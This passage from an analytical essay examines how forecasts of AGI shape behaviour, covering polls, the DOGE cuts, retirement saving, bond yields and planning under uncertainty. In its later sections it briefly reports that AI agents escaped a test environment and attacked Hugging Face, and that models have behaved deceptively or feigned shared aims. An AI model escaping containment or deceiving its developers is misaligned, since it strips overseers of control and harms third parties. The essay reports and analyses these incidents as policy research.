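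The polling is also inconsistent. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. A 2026 forum post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, says the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The polls may have asked different questions, but neither trend is reliable as it stands. The post also contrasts AI safety protests with town meetings about data centers, some so crowded that they had to move outdoors.

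If few people act on warnings of extinction, the warnings can hardly have drawn large numbers of people away from acting against present harms. But Trippenbach and colleagues also note that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public doesn't rank highly. The people in those groups hear the most about superintelligence, and none of these surveys measured how they divide their time between it and present harms.

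### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have studied the same question in other fields. To explain swings in environmental concern, Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry" and so worry less about one danger when another becomes prominent. After the 2008 recession, both Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh found that economic worries had displaced some concern about climate change.

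The pandemic allowed a stronger test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose COVID-19.

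Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020, although people were about as worried about climate change as before.

The drop is too large for dilution alone to explain. If the pandemic had taken up a third of all tweets and reduced every other subject's share proportionally, the share for "climate" would have fallen only to about 0.097%. Users who discuss public affairs may have switched from climate to the pandemic, or lockdown may have stopped the marches and meetings that usually give people something to post about. In either case, the pandemic seems to have displaced climate change more than it displaced less related subjects such as football. Present and future harms from AI are at least as closely related as climate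 change and the pandemic, since the same reporters, committees and grant programs often deal with both.

A person can stay worried about a subject for years without thinking about it, but attention takes time, and an hour that a committee spends on one hearing can't be used for another. The two are still connected. *Credible Threat*, which compared the coronavirus with climate change, found that people who felt more threatened by either were more willing to have the government pay for research on it. Lasting worry may therefore protect a subject's research budget even while the subject is out of the news.

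Other results are mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, cites studies in which worry about climate change did fall during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes three competing predictions: a new danger might use up people's capacity for worry, lead them to rerank their risks, or make them more anxious about everything. The rise in concern about immediate harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first study fits the last prediction. Deliberately reranking risks isn't distraction, though it would look the same as exhausted worry in a survey. Someone who weighs the evidence and decides that superintelligence matters more than biased software may be wrong, and the way to answer them is to argue about the risks.

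### How to test the rest of the claim

Reading about extinction does not seem to make ordinary people care much less about present harms, and existential risk does not dominate the news. Critics who claim otherwise should drop those claims. The evidence includes little on whether officials, editors and funders shift time and money away from present concerns, and nothing on whether a confidently predicted date or a promise of abundance leads people to postpone work or lose hope.

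The share of attention that institutions give to distant risks cannot alone show whether those risks crowd out present harms, because total attention to AI can grow. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, 10 on distant risks and 90 on present harms. If warnings raise the distant share to 25% and the total stays at 100, present harms lose 15 hours. If the same warnings also make AI a bigger issue and the total rises to 130, present harms get 97.5 hours. Any total above 120 gives them more time than before. Researchers would have to measure both the share and the total, and find out which other subjects the extra 30 hours came from.

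An experiment could isolate the effect of the forecast. Researchers would randomly assign grant officers, legislative staff and editors to receive a briefing with no forecast, a wide range of dates, a confident date with a warning, or the same date with a promise of abundance. Each person would divide a fixed, hypothetical budget among present harms from AI, distant risks from AI and problems unrelated to AI, then do it again a few months later. If the standard deviation of answers is about 20 percentage points, 250 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. Recruiting a thousand officials would be hard, and dividing a hypothetical budget is easier than cutting a colleague's program. A foundation could run a better test by randomly choosing which of its panels receive a briefing before a real round of grants.

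To study the forecasts' effect on past decisions, researchers would need to compare institutions that encountered them at different times, such as legislatures that the same group of advocates briefed in different years. Simply comparing the years before and after 2023 would not isolate that effect, because ChatGPT, the extinction statement and a surge of investment came within months of each other. If funding to address present harms fell after each briefing, but not in legislatures that had yet to be briefed, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

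## What people and institutions have done because of the forecasts

Nobody seems to have run such a comparison yet, so the evidence of what the forecasts led people to do comes from individual cases. An act that fits a forecast may have had another cause. The evidence is strongest when someone gave the forecast as a reason at the time, lost something by acting on it, and behaved differently from people in the same position who did not believe it. Hardly any known case meets all three conditions.

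### Cuts to the American civil service

The most serious claim is that speculation about AGI helped to inspire the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the project through which Elon Musk and the Trump administration cut the federal workforce in 2025. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make this argument, which Farrell summarizes in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*. Someone who thinks that officials exist to carry out the leader's program, and that a machine will soon do this more reliably, will see little harm in dismissing the officials.

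Their most direct evidence is a conversation one of them had with a person close to DOGE shortly after Donald Trump won his second term. When asked whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security, the person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. The speaker used a confident, dated forecast to justify the cuts before they happened. But the speaker is anonymous and may not have decided anything, and people often give whichever reason is convenient.

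Similar ideas were circulating near the administration. Dean Ball, who later drafted much of its AI Action Plan, wrote that executives would soon command thousands or millions of AI agents that did exactly as they were told. He noted that this technology was arriving just as Republicans were claiming more direct presidential control over the executive branch. His remarks don't show that any official lost a job because someone connected the two.

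Farrell and Shalizi write that the cuts had "many overlapping causes". Some conservatives distrusted the federal bureaucracy as a "deep state" and wanted a smaller one that obeyed the president. In Programmable Mutter, Farrell says he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had been reading online manifestos that mix technology with reactionary politics. Vought could have favored the same cuts without having heard of AGI.

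The forecast therefore probably mattered most because anyone who wants to dismiss experts has to explain who will do their work, and can say that AGI will. One could test this by checking where DOGE cut most. If it spared jobs that it thought AI could not do, the forecast probably guided its choices. If it mainly cut agencies that the administration disliked, the forecast was more likely an excuse. DOGE did use language models and AI agents, often very badly according to Farrell and Shalizi, but that does not show that its officials expected AGI.

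### Racing because others believe

Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming transformation creates competitive pressure to be first. Vinge had argued that a race would follow from the advantages superhuman machines would actually bring. In Fisher and Severini's account, belief in those advantages is enough, so a race could begin even if the belief is false.

Suppose that being first to a transformative AI is worth $1 trillion to a company, and that spending $10 billion now would raise its chance of being first by 5 percentage points if the technology arrives soon. If the technology is certain to arrive soon, the spending is worth $50 billion. If the chance of its arriving soon is only 10%, the spending is worth $5 billion, which is less than it costs. The break-even chance is 20%, so a company that raises its estimate from 10% to 30% will decide to spend, although nothing about the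 technology has changed. Its rivals may then take the spending as a sign that it knows something and raise their own estimates.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, expected companies to build too much computing capacity, because "the memo has gone out" that everyone needs more energy and more computers. Ordinary business also explains much of this building, since a company that sells AI programming tools needs chips whether or not it believes in a singularity. To isolate the effect of that belief, researchers would have to find spending that a company could not expect to recover from ordinary products.

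If the race brings the technology sooner, the forecast will have been partly self-fulfilling. Moore's law is a well-known example of how this can happen. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, and by when, to keep up the pace.

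The roadmaps let companies coordinate their work. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, light sources, chemicals and design software, which different companies make, and a better lens is little use if the chemicals are not ready. A lens maker that trusted the roadmap could start work years ahead, because it knew when the other suppliers planned to be ready. A chipmaker could also expect its rivals to meet the schedule, so falling behind was dangerous, and companies kept adding researchers to keep up. If they had all expected chips to improve half as fast, they might well have planned for that instead.

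Belief in the schedule did not remove physical limits, however, and by the mid-2010s chipmakers were struggling to keep to it. The roadmaps broke a familiar process into parts, and each supplier knew roughly what its part had to do. AGI is a harder case because nobody has a comparable list for it. Confidence that AGI is coming can attract money, chips and researchers, which makes a serious attempt more likely but doesn't guarantee that it will work. A race to build AGI could even make the forecast wrong, if it led to an accident that made governments stop the work or to losses that drove investors away.

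### Schmidt on climate goals

A forecast can also lead people to leave present problems for a future machine. Critics often cite Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. On October 1, 2024, he spoke at an energy summit in Washington held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that he funds, according to the critical technology blog Disconnect. Someone asked whether his ambitions for AI were compatible with climate targets. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports that he answered "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" and that the energy needs of AI would swamp any savings. He said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem.

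Schmidt's answer combines a forecast about politics with one about technology. He thinks countries will miss their targets because they "are not organized" to meet them, which could be true even if AI stopped improving. Expecting to miss a target doesn't by itself justify giving up on it, because a small miss does less damage than a large one. The rest of his argument depends on his bet on AI, which assumes that a later machine could undo the harm the additional emissions do in the meantime.

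Elsayed-Ali (2025) connects Schmidt's remark with an essay published a month earlier, in which Sam Altman lists "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that AI will make possible. Elsayed-Ali considers such predictions wildly optimistic, but he thinks AI could help countries meet important climate targets if governments also limit its environmental harm. If he is right, nobody has to make the choice Schmidt suggests between AI and the targets.

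Schmidt's remark is weak evidence that anyone has acted on the forecasts, because he no longer ran Google and did not announce a decision. Google had already reported in July 2024 that its emissions were 48% higher than in 2019, largely because of its data centers, according to Axios reporting relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation. His words in October cannot have caused that increase, and Google still had an official goal of net-zero emissions by 2030. The remark shows how an influential person justifies delay. Much stronger evidence would be a company or government that canceled a climate measure and gave future AI as its reason.

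### Saving for retirement

Musk gave more personal advice on the podcast *Moonshots* in January 2026. He said that people should not worry about "squirreling money away" for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because AI and robots would end scarcity and "it won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* quotes him as adding a condition, that saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". Listeners who stop saving could be short of money in retirement if the predictions are wrong, a risk that Musk, the richest person in the world, does not face.

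Few people seem to have been convinced to stop saving. When Business Insider asked newsletter readers whether they trusted AI enough to do so, about 200 replied, and roughly 94% said they would keep saving. The respondents were self-selected, and readers of a business newsletter probably save more than most people, so the poll is weak evidence about the public.

Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), told *The Atlantic* that he no longer saves for retirement because "I just don't expect the world to be around" (quoted in Tangermann, *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*). This is unusually clear evidence that a forecast changed someone's behavior, because Soares gives it as his reason and will be poorer in old age if he is wrong. But he works on extinction risk for a living, so his choice doesn't show what other people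 do.

Surveys cover many more people, but most ask about attitudes rather than actions, and AI is only one of several worries. A June 2026 poll of 2,032 Americans for the financial company Thrivent found that 47% of those not yet retired doubted they would be able to retire fully. In InvestmentNews' *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds*, a commentator attributes this pessimism to the cost of living, longer lives and economic uncertainty as well as to AI. People who doubt they can retire might save less because saving seems hopeless, or more because they are frightened.

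Many young people were already discouraged about saving before AI chatbots became widely known. In a 2022 survey by the investment company Fidelity, 45% of workers aged 18 to 35 saw no point in saving for retirement "until things return to normal". Fortune (2022) reported this in March, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and mentioned inflation, housing costs, the pandemic, climate change and the war in Ukraine. If a survey today found the same percentage, it would not be evidence that AI had changed young people's attitudes to saving.

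Fear of losing a job is different from belief in a singularity. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) reports that in a December 2025 survey, about 10% of respondents feared that AI would take their job, while 60% expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry. A worker who expects a layoff has good reason to save more, the reverse of what Musk recommends. A survey that asks only whether people are "worried about AI" could therefore group people who save more with people who save less.

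Choices of study and career are just as hard to interpret. A student may give up programming because she expects superintelligence, or because she has heard that companies are hiring fewer junior programmers. The forecasts have clearly influenced some careers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger he foresaw, and many of the thousands of conference papers on AI safety are by people who chose the field because they fear catastrophe. But these people are a small, self-selected group. To learn about students in general, researchers would have to survey the same students over several years and check whether their forecasts changed before their plans did.

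### Why abundance and extinction should both raise interest rates

Musk and Soares expect opposite futures but draw the same conclusion about saving. If enough people with money acted on that conclusion, interest rates would reflect it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

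A lender gives up spending now in order to spend more later. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little need of extra money then, so they prefer to borrow or spend today. People who expect to be dead in twenty years have no use for the money at all. In both cases fewer people want to lend, and borrowers have to offer more interest. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses this as

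r = ρ + γg + x,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1% and γ is 2, ordinary growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 5%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold for transformative AI, gives 61%. Ordinary growth with a 5% yearly chance of extinction gives 10%.

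Those figures assume that investors are sure of what is coming. If they think a transformation is merely possible, the effect is much smaller. Take a bond that pays out in 30 years, and let p be the chance that the money will by then be practically worthless to its owner, who will be either dead or enormously rich. Investors will pay only a fraction 1 − p of the usual price, which raises the yearly return on the bond by about −ln(1 − p)/30:

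| Chance of a transformation within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 7.7 percentage points |

A change of a third of a point could easily come from a budget deficit or a central bank, so interest rates can't show whether investors see a 10% chance, though a 90% chance would be hard to miss. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, in an online post in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Either way, investors as a whole were not behaving as though a singularity was nearly certain.

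The argument depends on growth and interest rates moving together, which earlier studies had questioned. Chow and colleagues compared rates on inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher rates tended to precede faster growth. The record is short, with American data beginning in 1999, and 20-year periods that start a year apart overlap almost completely. A larger comparison, using inflation forecasts from 89 countries, gave similar results, but no country in these data has grown by close to 30% a year.

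### Bond yields around the release of new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined how yields on American government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return that a buyer gets at the current price. Yields should rise if a release makes investors expect either abundance or extinction sooner.

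Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks after the model's release. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release, possibly because outside experts often get to try a model early.

Releases don't all carry the same news, so Andrews and Farboodi divided them by what happened on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Around 17 releases the site's median date for AGI moved closer, and around 13 it moved further away. Andrews and Farboodi then checked how often chance would produce changes as large as the ones they saw. One test compares the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The other keeps the spacing of the releases but shifts the series of yields backwards or forwards in time. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the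 p-values were:

| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| AGI forecast moved closer | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| AGI forecast moved further away | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The fall in yields is therefore clearest around releases that made AI seem to be progressing faster. It remained when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news. Dropping any one release from the sample made little difference, but dropping certain groups of two or three meant the result was no longer statistically significant. One of the release dates, March 14, 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when bond markets were moving for reasons unrelated to AI.

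In their simplest model, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity. The second figure is twice the first because they set γ to 2, as in the example above. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by about 1.5 points in total, which is hard to believe when companies were spending huge sums in expectation of faster growth. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of the paper, concluded that investors were expecting less growth, less danger of extinction, or both. The July 2026 version treats this as one of several possible readings.

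Other economists have tried to explain how good news about AI could lower yields. Caleb Maresca of New York University suggests that the people who set the price of safe bonds may not be the ones who gain from AI. If AI makes shareholders rich and workers insecure, the workers may want to hold more safe bonds, and their demand pushes yields down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his result that growth could rise from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans fell to nearly zero. In an earlier model (Maresca, 2025), people compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, and their beliefs alone push interest rates up. Both models are reasonable, so an economist can't tell from the interest rate alone which beliefs lie behind it.

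In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig propose that faster growth would make American government bonds safer by helping the government repay its debts. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in it. A further complication is the economist Daniel Björkegren's finding, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), that yields fall when a company keeps its model private but rise when it lets anyone download it.

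If the result holds up, investors trade on news about AI even in a market with no direct connection to it. That is stronger evidence of belief than a survey, because the traders have money at stake. But it doesn't show what they believe, and a tenth of a percentage point is far less than a confident forecast of a singularity would produce. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers have also been debating how AI will affect interest rates, so a forecast could eventually change mortgage costs whether or not it comes true.

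### When forecasts lead to caution

Forecasts have also led people to act on AI sooner. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. Less than two weeks later, Fisher and Severini report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed measures for governing AI worldwide. He said that scientists and experts had "called on the world to act" and that "we must take those warnings seriously". Guterres thus named the forecast as his reason at the time, which nobody with power over DOGE is known to have done. Even so, ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention to AI that spring, and he might have proposed something similar a few months later without the statement.

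The calls for caution in 2026 are harder to attribute to forecasts, because by then AI had done real damage. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that AI has begun to improve itself "across the industry". He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

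Some of this caution came before the attack. Amodei's colleague Jack Clark had already spoken in favor of a slowdown in his May lecture, where he also forecast that AI would soon design its own successors. The forecast was therefore probably enough to produce his opinion, but Anthropic made its commitment only after the summer's incidents.

The measures themselves also suggest whether a forecast or an incident prompted them. An escape from a test environment is a reason to build better test environments and let outsiders inspect them, even for someone who thinks a singularity is nonsense. The same reasoning can explain OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). An agreement to slow the whole industry makes much more sense as a response to a forecast, because it is aimed at systems that do not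 exist yet. Outside evaluators would be useful in either case, so the commitment to use them doesn't show whether the incident or the forecast persuaded Amodei.

Critics suspect a third motive, self-interest. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that some of those who warn about AI are executives who would make more money if regulation kept new competitors out. Carissa Véliz likewise sees many predictions as bids for power. One way to judge such suspicions is to look at what a company gives up by being cautious. Anthropic gives up some secrecy and staff time by admitting evaluators, but it need not delay any model. Admitting evaluators was the only one of Amodei's three proposals that the company promised to carry out whatever its rivals did.

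## How to act when the date is disputed

Outside evaluators are useful in an AI company whether a singularity is two years away or will never come, so people who disagree about the date can still agree to have them. Other measures help only if a singularity comes soon, or only if it doesn't. Even for these, people may not need to agree on an exact date, because the same plan can be best over a wide range of probabilities that a singularity is near.

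### Three plans

Suppose a government doesn't know whether an intelligence explosion will come early, meaning within five years, or late, which here includes never. It could commit everything to early arrival and take most of its money and staff away from other problems. It could ignore the possibility. Or it could hedge, by starting the slowest preparations now and deciding on the rest when it knows more. The payoffs in this table are made-up numbers, and higher is better:

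| Plan | Early arrival | Late arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 90 | 20 | 80 |
| Ignore | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Hedge | 65 | 85 | 25 |

The regret of a plan is the gap between its result and the best result any of the plans would have achieved in the same future. If the explosion comes early, hedging yields 65 and committing would have yielded 90, so the regret of hedging is 25. If it comes late, the regret is 15, so hedging comes close to the best result in both cases but doesn't achieve it in either.

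If p is the chance of early arrival, committing yields 20 + 70p on average, ignoring yields 100 − 100p, and hedging yields 85 − 20p. Hedging therefore has the highest expected value when p is between about 0.19 and 0.72. An official who puts the chance at 25% and a colleague who puts it at 65% should both hedge, despite their large disagreement.

Hedging also leaves the government free to use what it learns. If p is 0.5, hedging yields 75 on average. A government that learned the date first and still had time to carry out the best plan would average 95. The value of being able to decide later, when more is known, is called option value, and here it could add at most 20 points. MacAskill's viatopia applies the same idea to a whole society.

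### When options expire

The hedge yields 65 only if the government can still expand its preparations after it sees an explosion coming. If the warning leaves too little time, the hedge's early payoff drops to 30, and hedging is best only if p is between about 0.33 and 0.52. The official at 25% should then ignore the possibility and the colleague at 65% should commit everything to it, so they can't agree on a plan without resolving their disagreement about the date. If the payoff drops below about 17, hedging isn't the best plan at any probability.

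The best argument against waiting in order to keep options open is that some options disappear in the meantime. For example, governments could monitor the data centers where companies train AI models, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. International rules may also come too late. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations.

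Acting, like waiting, can close off options. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back once other people have copied them. Laws are usually easier to reverse. In the 1990s the American government restricted encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) recounts, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A government unsure whether to act or wait can at least compare how hard each mistake would be to undo.

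### Planning for many futures at once

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, offer a method for choosing a plan when people can't agree on probabilities. (This Popper is Steven, not Karl.) They call the situation deep uncertainty: analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the world works, how likely each possibility is, or how good each outcome would be. Their method, robust decision making, has the following steps:

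1. Build a computer model that can produce hundreds to millions of plausible futures.
2. Calculate the regret of each plan in each future, and repeat this for each set of values that the people involved hold.
3. Look for a plan whose regret is small in nearly all of them. Such plans usually adapt, so they state which signs to watch for and how to respond.
4. Have the computer search for futures in which the plan does badly.
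5. Improve the plan, or decide that those futures are too implausible to worry about.

The statistician L. J. Savage had earlier described a simpler rule, which is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. It ignores probability. In the example with the expired option, hedging's largest regret is 60, still the smallest of the three, so the rule favors hedging even for someone who is 90% sure of early arrival. That person would get 83 on average by committing and about 36 by hedging. Lempert and colleagues also note that the rule counts a view the same however few people hold it, that participants can manipulate the result by lying about what they expect, and that one very unlikely disaster can determine the choice. They instead use regret to find a plan's weak points and let people judge how much those matter.

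They tested the method on economic growth and the environment. One plan set a firm limit on pollution per dollar of output. In its worst case, cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and keeping to the limit wrecked their economies. A more flexible plan relaxed the limit whenever the yearly cost passed 1% of GDP. It did about as well as the firm limit in most of the futures they compared, and much better where economies grew fast and pollution per dollar fell slowly. But it failed in a future where pollution was expensive to cut and people's health was very sensitive to it. The plan relaxed the limit, pollution grew, and epidemics killed large numbers of people. An AI policy that exempts companies from safeguards when they cost too much could fail in the same way, because safety may be most expensive when the danger is greatest.

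The method depends on which futures the computer model includes. Lempert and colleagues would rather include an impossible future than leave out an important one, and they had experts invent surprises to test their plan. For a singularity, however, the model would have to include machines that nobody has invented, and Karl Popper's argument suggests that it would miss some of what matters. Lempert and colleagues also warn that people sometimes pretend to plan adaptively to put off a hard choice or leave it to someone else. This is harder to do if the plan specifies in advance which sign requires which response.

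### Preparing for harm without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand, but nobody has similar records or a precise model for AI. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and they divide the policies that promote it into four groups:

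- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets
- building knowledge and skills, for example through research on AI risks and by hiring technical experts in government
- preparing defenses that help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and control over it more widely, through open models, competition, and several regulators instead of one.

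Narayanan and Kapoor describe every group of policies except the last as "no regret". They use the phrase more loosely than Lempert and colleagues would, since money spent on one defense might have done more good elsewhere, but these policies would be useful in almost any future. The last group, which would spread AI widely, would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend doing this cautiously and being ready to change course. Relying on being able to change course is the weakest part of their proposal, because nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

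Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people have defended themselves against dangerous software in the past without restricting access to it. Software that finds security flaws far faster than people do has been freely available for years, and defenders have used it to repair the flaws. They admit that in the early years of the Internet, worms did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds brought down leading websites. But those attacks are a poor guide to a catastrophe that might kill everyone.

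Building resilience also takes action by many more people than restricting a few AI companies. A president can issue an order to the companies, but protecting hospitals, schools and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think the American federal government is bad at this, which helps explain why it has invested so little in resilience.

### Promises with a trigger

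An if-then commitment ties precautions to what AI can do instead of to a date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has some dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not. Nordmann complained that people come to treat an "if" as a fact, but these commitments require someone to test whether the "if" is true.

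Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon, with perhaps more than a 10% chance of success. Its developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get this help and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights. If it couldn't do both, it would not release or even keep the model. People who expect such a model soon can accept this commitment because they expect it to bring safeguards soon, and people who doubt the model will ever exist can accept it because they expect it to require little more than testing.

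The tests are a weak point because nobody could permit the most informative one, in which novices would try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably not dangerous, unless the testers failed to get its best performance, but good results don't establish that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests that safeguards should apply when tests show that a model is getting close to the dangerous capability.

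He doesn't expect voluntary promises to restrain companies for long when there is a lot of money to be made, and he wants governments to turn the commitments that work into law. Until then, he suggests that a company might include an escape clause, which would let it stop complying if a competitor that isn't complying is close to building a more capable model. The clause protects a careful company from losing to a less careful competitor, but like the flexible limit on pollution, it removes the restriction when people may need it most.

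A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that AI has already passed the points at which people would once have wanted to stop. In 2020, someone might have proposed pausing development if AI ever behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, and there has been no general halt. Triggers for a pause are easy to choose in hindsight, and no company had made this promise in 2020. Still, the post shows why a trigger has to be precise, since developers could argue for years about what counts as deception.

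Some people want to write if-then commitments into a treaty between the most powerful countries. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* includes the objection that countries would race to the brink and hope they could stop there.

### The time before a capability spreads

Restricting access to dangerous AI gets harder as more companies learn to build it, and it blocks good uses as well as bad ones. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) therefore urged governments to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. The first model with a given ability may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but a couple of years later a model with the same ability can often run on a good gaming computer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between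 an adaptation buffer and suggests using it to prepare. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available.

She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restrictions on AI would similarly become more intrusive and less effective every year.

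During the buffer, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, prepare to produce vaccines quickly, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their security. Better forecasts would lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, and developers could delay its end by keeping their newest models private for some months or years. Toner supports such temporary delays.

But the buffer may be much shorter than a couple of years. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best AI and what the public can use at a few months at most. They are measuring something different from Toner, since a model may be available online long before it can run on a home computer. But a criminal may not need to run it at home. If the buffer lasted only six months, a hospital that takes 18 months to replace its old software would be exposed for a year.

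Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have a lot of experience with criminals who get better tools but none with machines more intelligent than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines.

### When the warning comes late

These approaches depend on warning to different degrees:

| Approach | What triggers action | Who must act | If the warning comes late |
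|---|---|---|---|
| Robust decision making | A sign named in the plan | The planners and their successors | They are still following a plan for a slower future |
| Resilience | Nothing, since most of the work starts now | Legislatures, agencies, hospitals, utilities and software makers | Finished defenses limit the damage |
| If-then commitments | A test showing that a dangerous capability is near | Developers, later also auditors and regulators | The developer has to stop or break its promise |
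| Adaptation buffers | A clear forecast of a dangerous capability | Governments at every level, companies and individuals | The capability spreads before the defenses are ready |

Faster progress leaves less time to prepare after a warning sign. Suppose a developer has promised to complete its safeguards before a model becomes dangerous, and starts work on them when a model reaches a quarter of the dangerous level of ability. The developer has eight months if ability doubles every four months, but only two if AI has begun to speed up its own development and ability doubles every month. Safeguards that take six months to build would be ready two months early at the slower rate and four months late at the faster one.

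Plans that wait for a warning sign are therefore especially likely to fail in an intelligence explosion. A developer could instead start work at a sixteenth of the dangerous level, but at the faster rate that would leave it four months, which is still too short. Starting that early would also mean building safeguards against many capabilities that never become dangerous, which skeptics have good reason to resist.

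### What believers and skeptics can both support

In November 2025 three authors of *AI 2027*, who think an intelligence explosion is likely within a decade, joined Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like electricity or the Internet. Their joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, supports several measures:

- Developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their systems.
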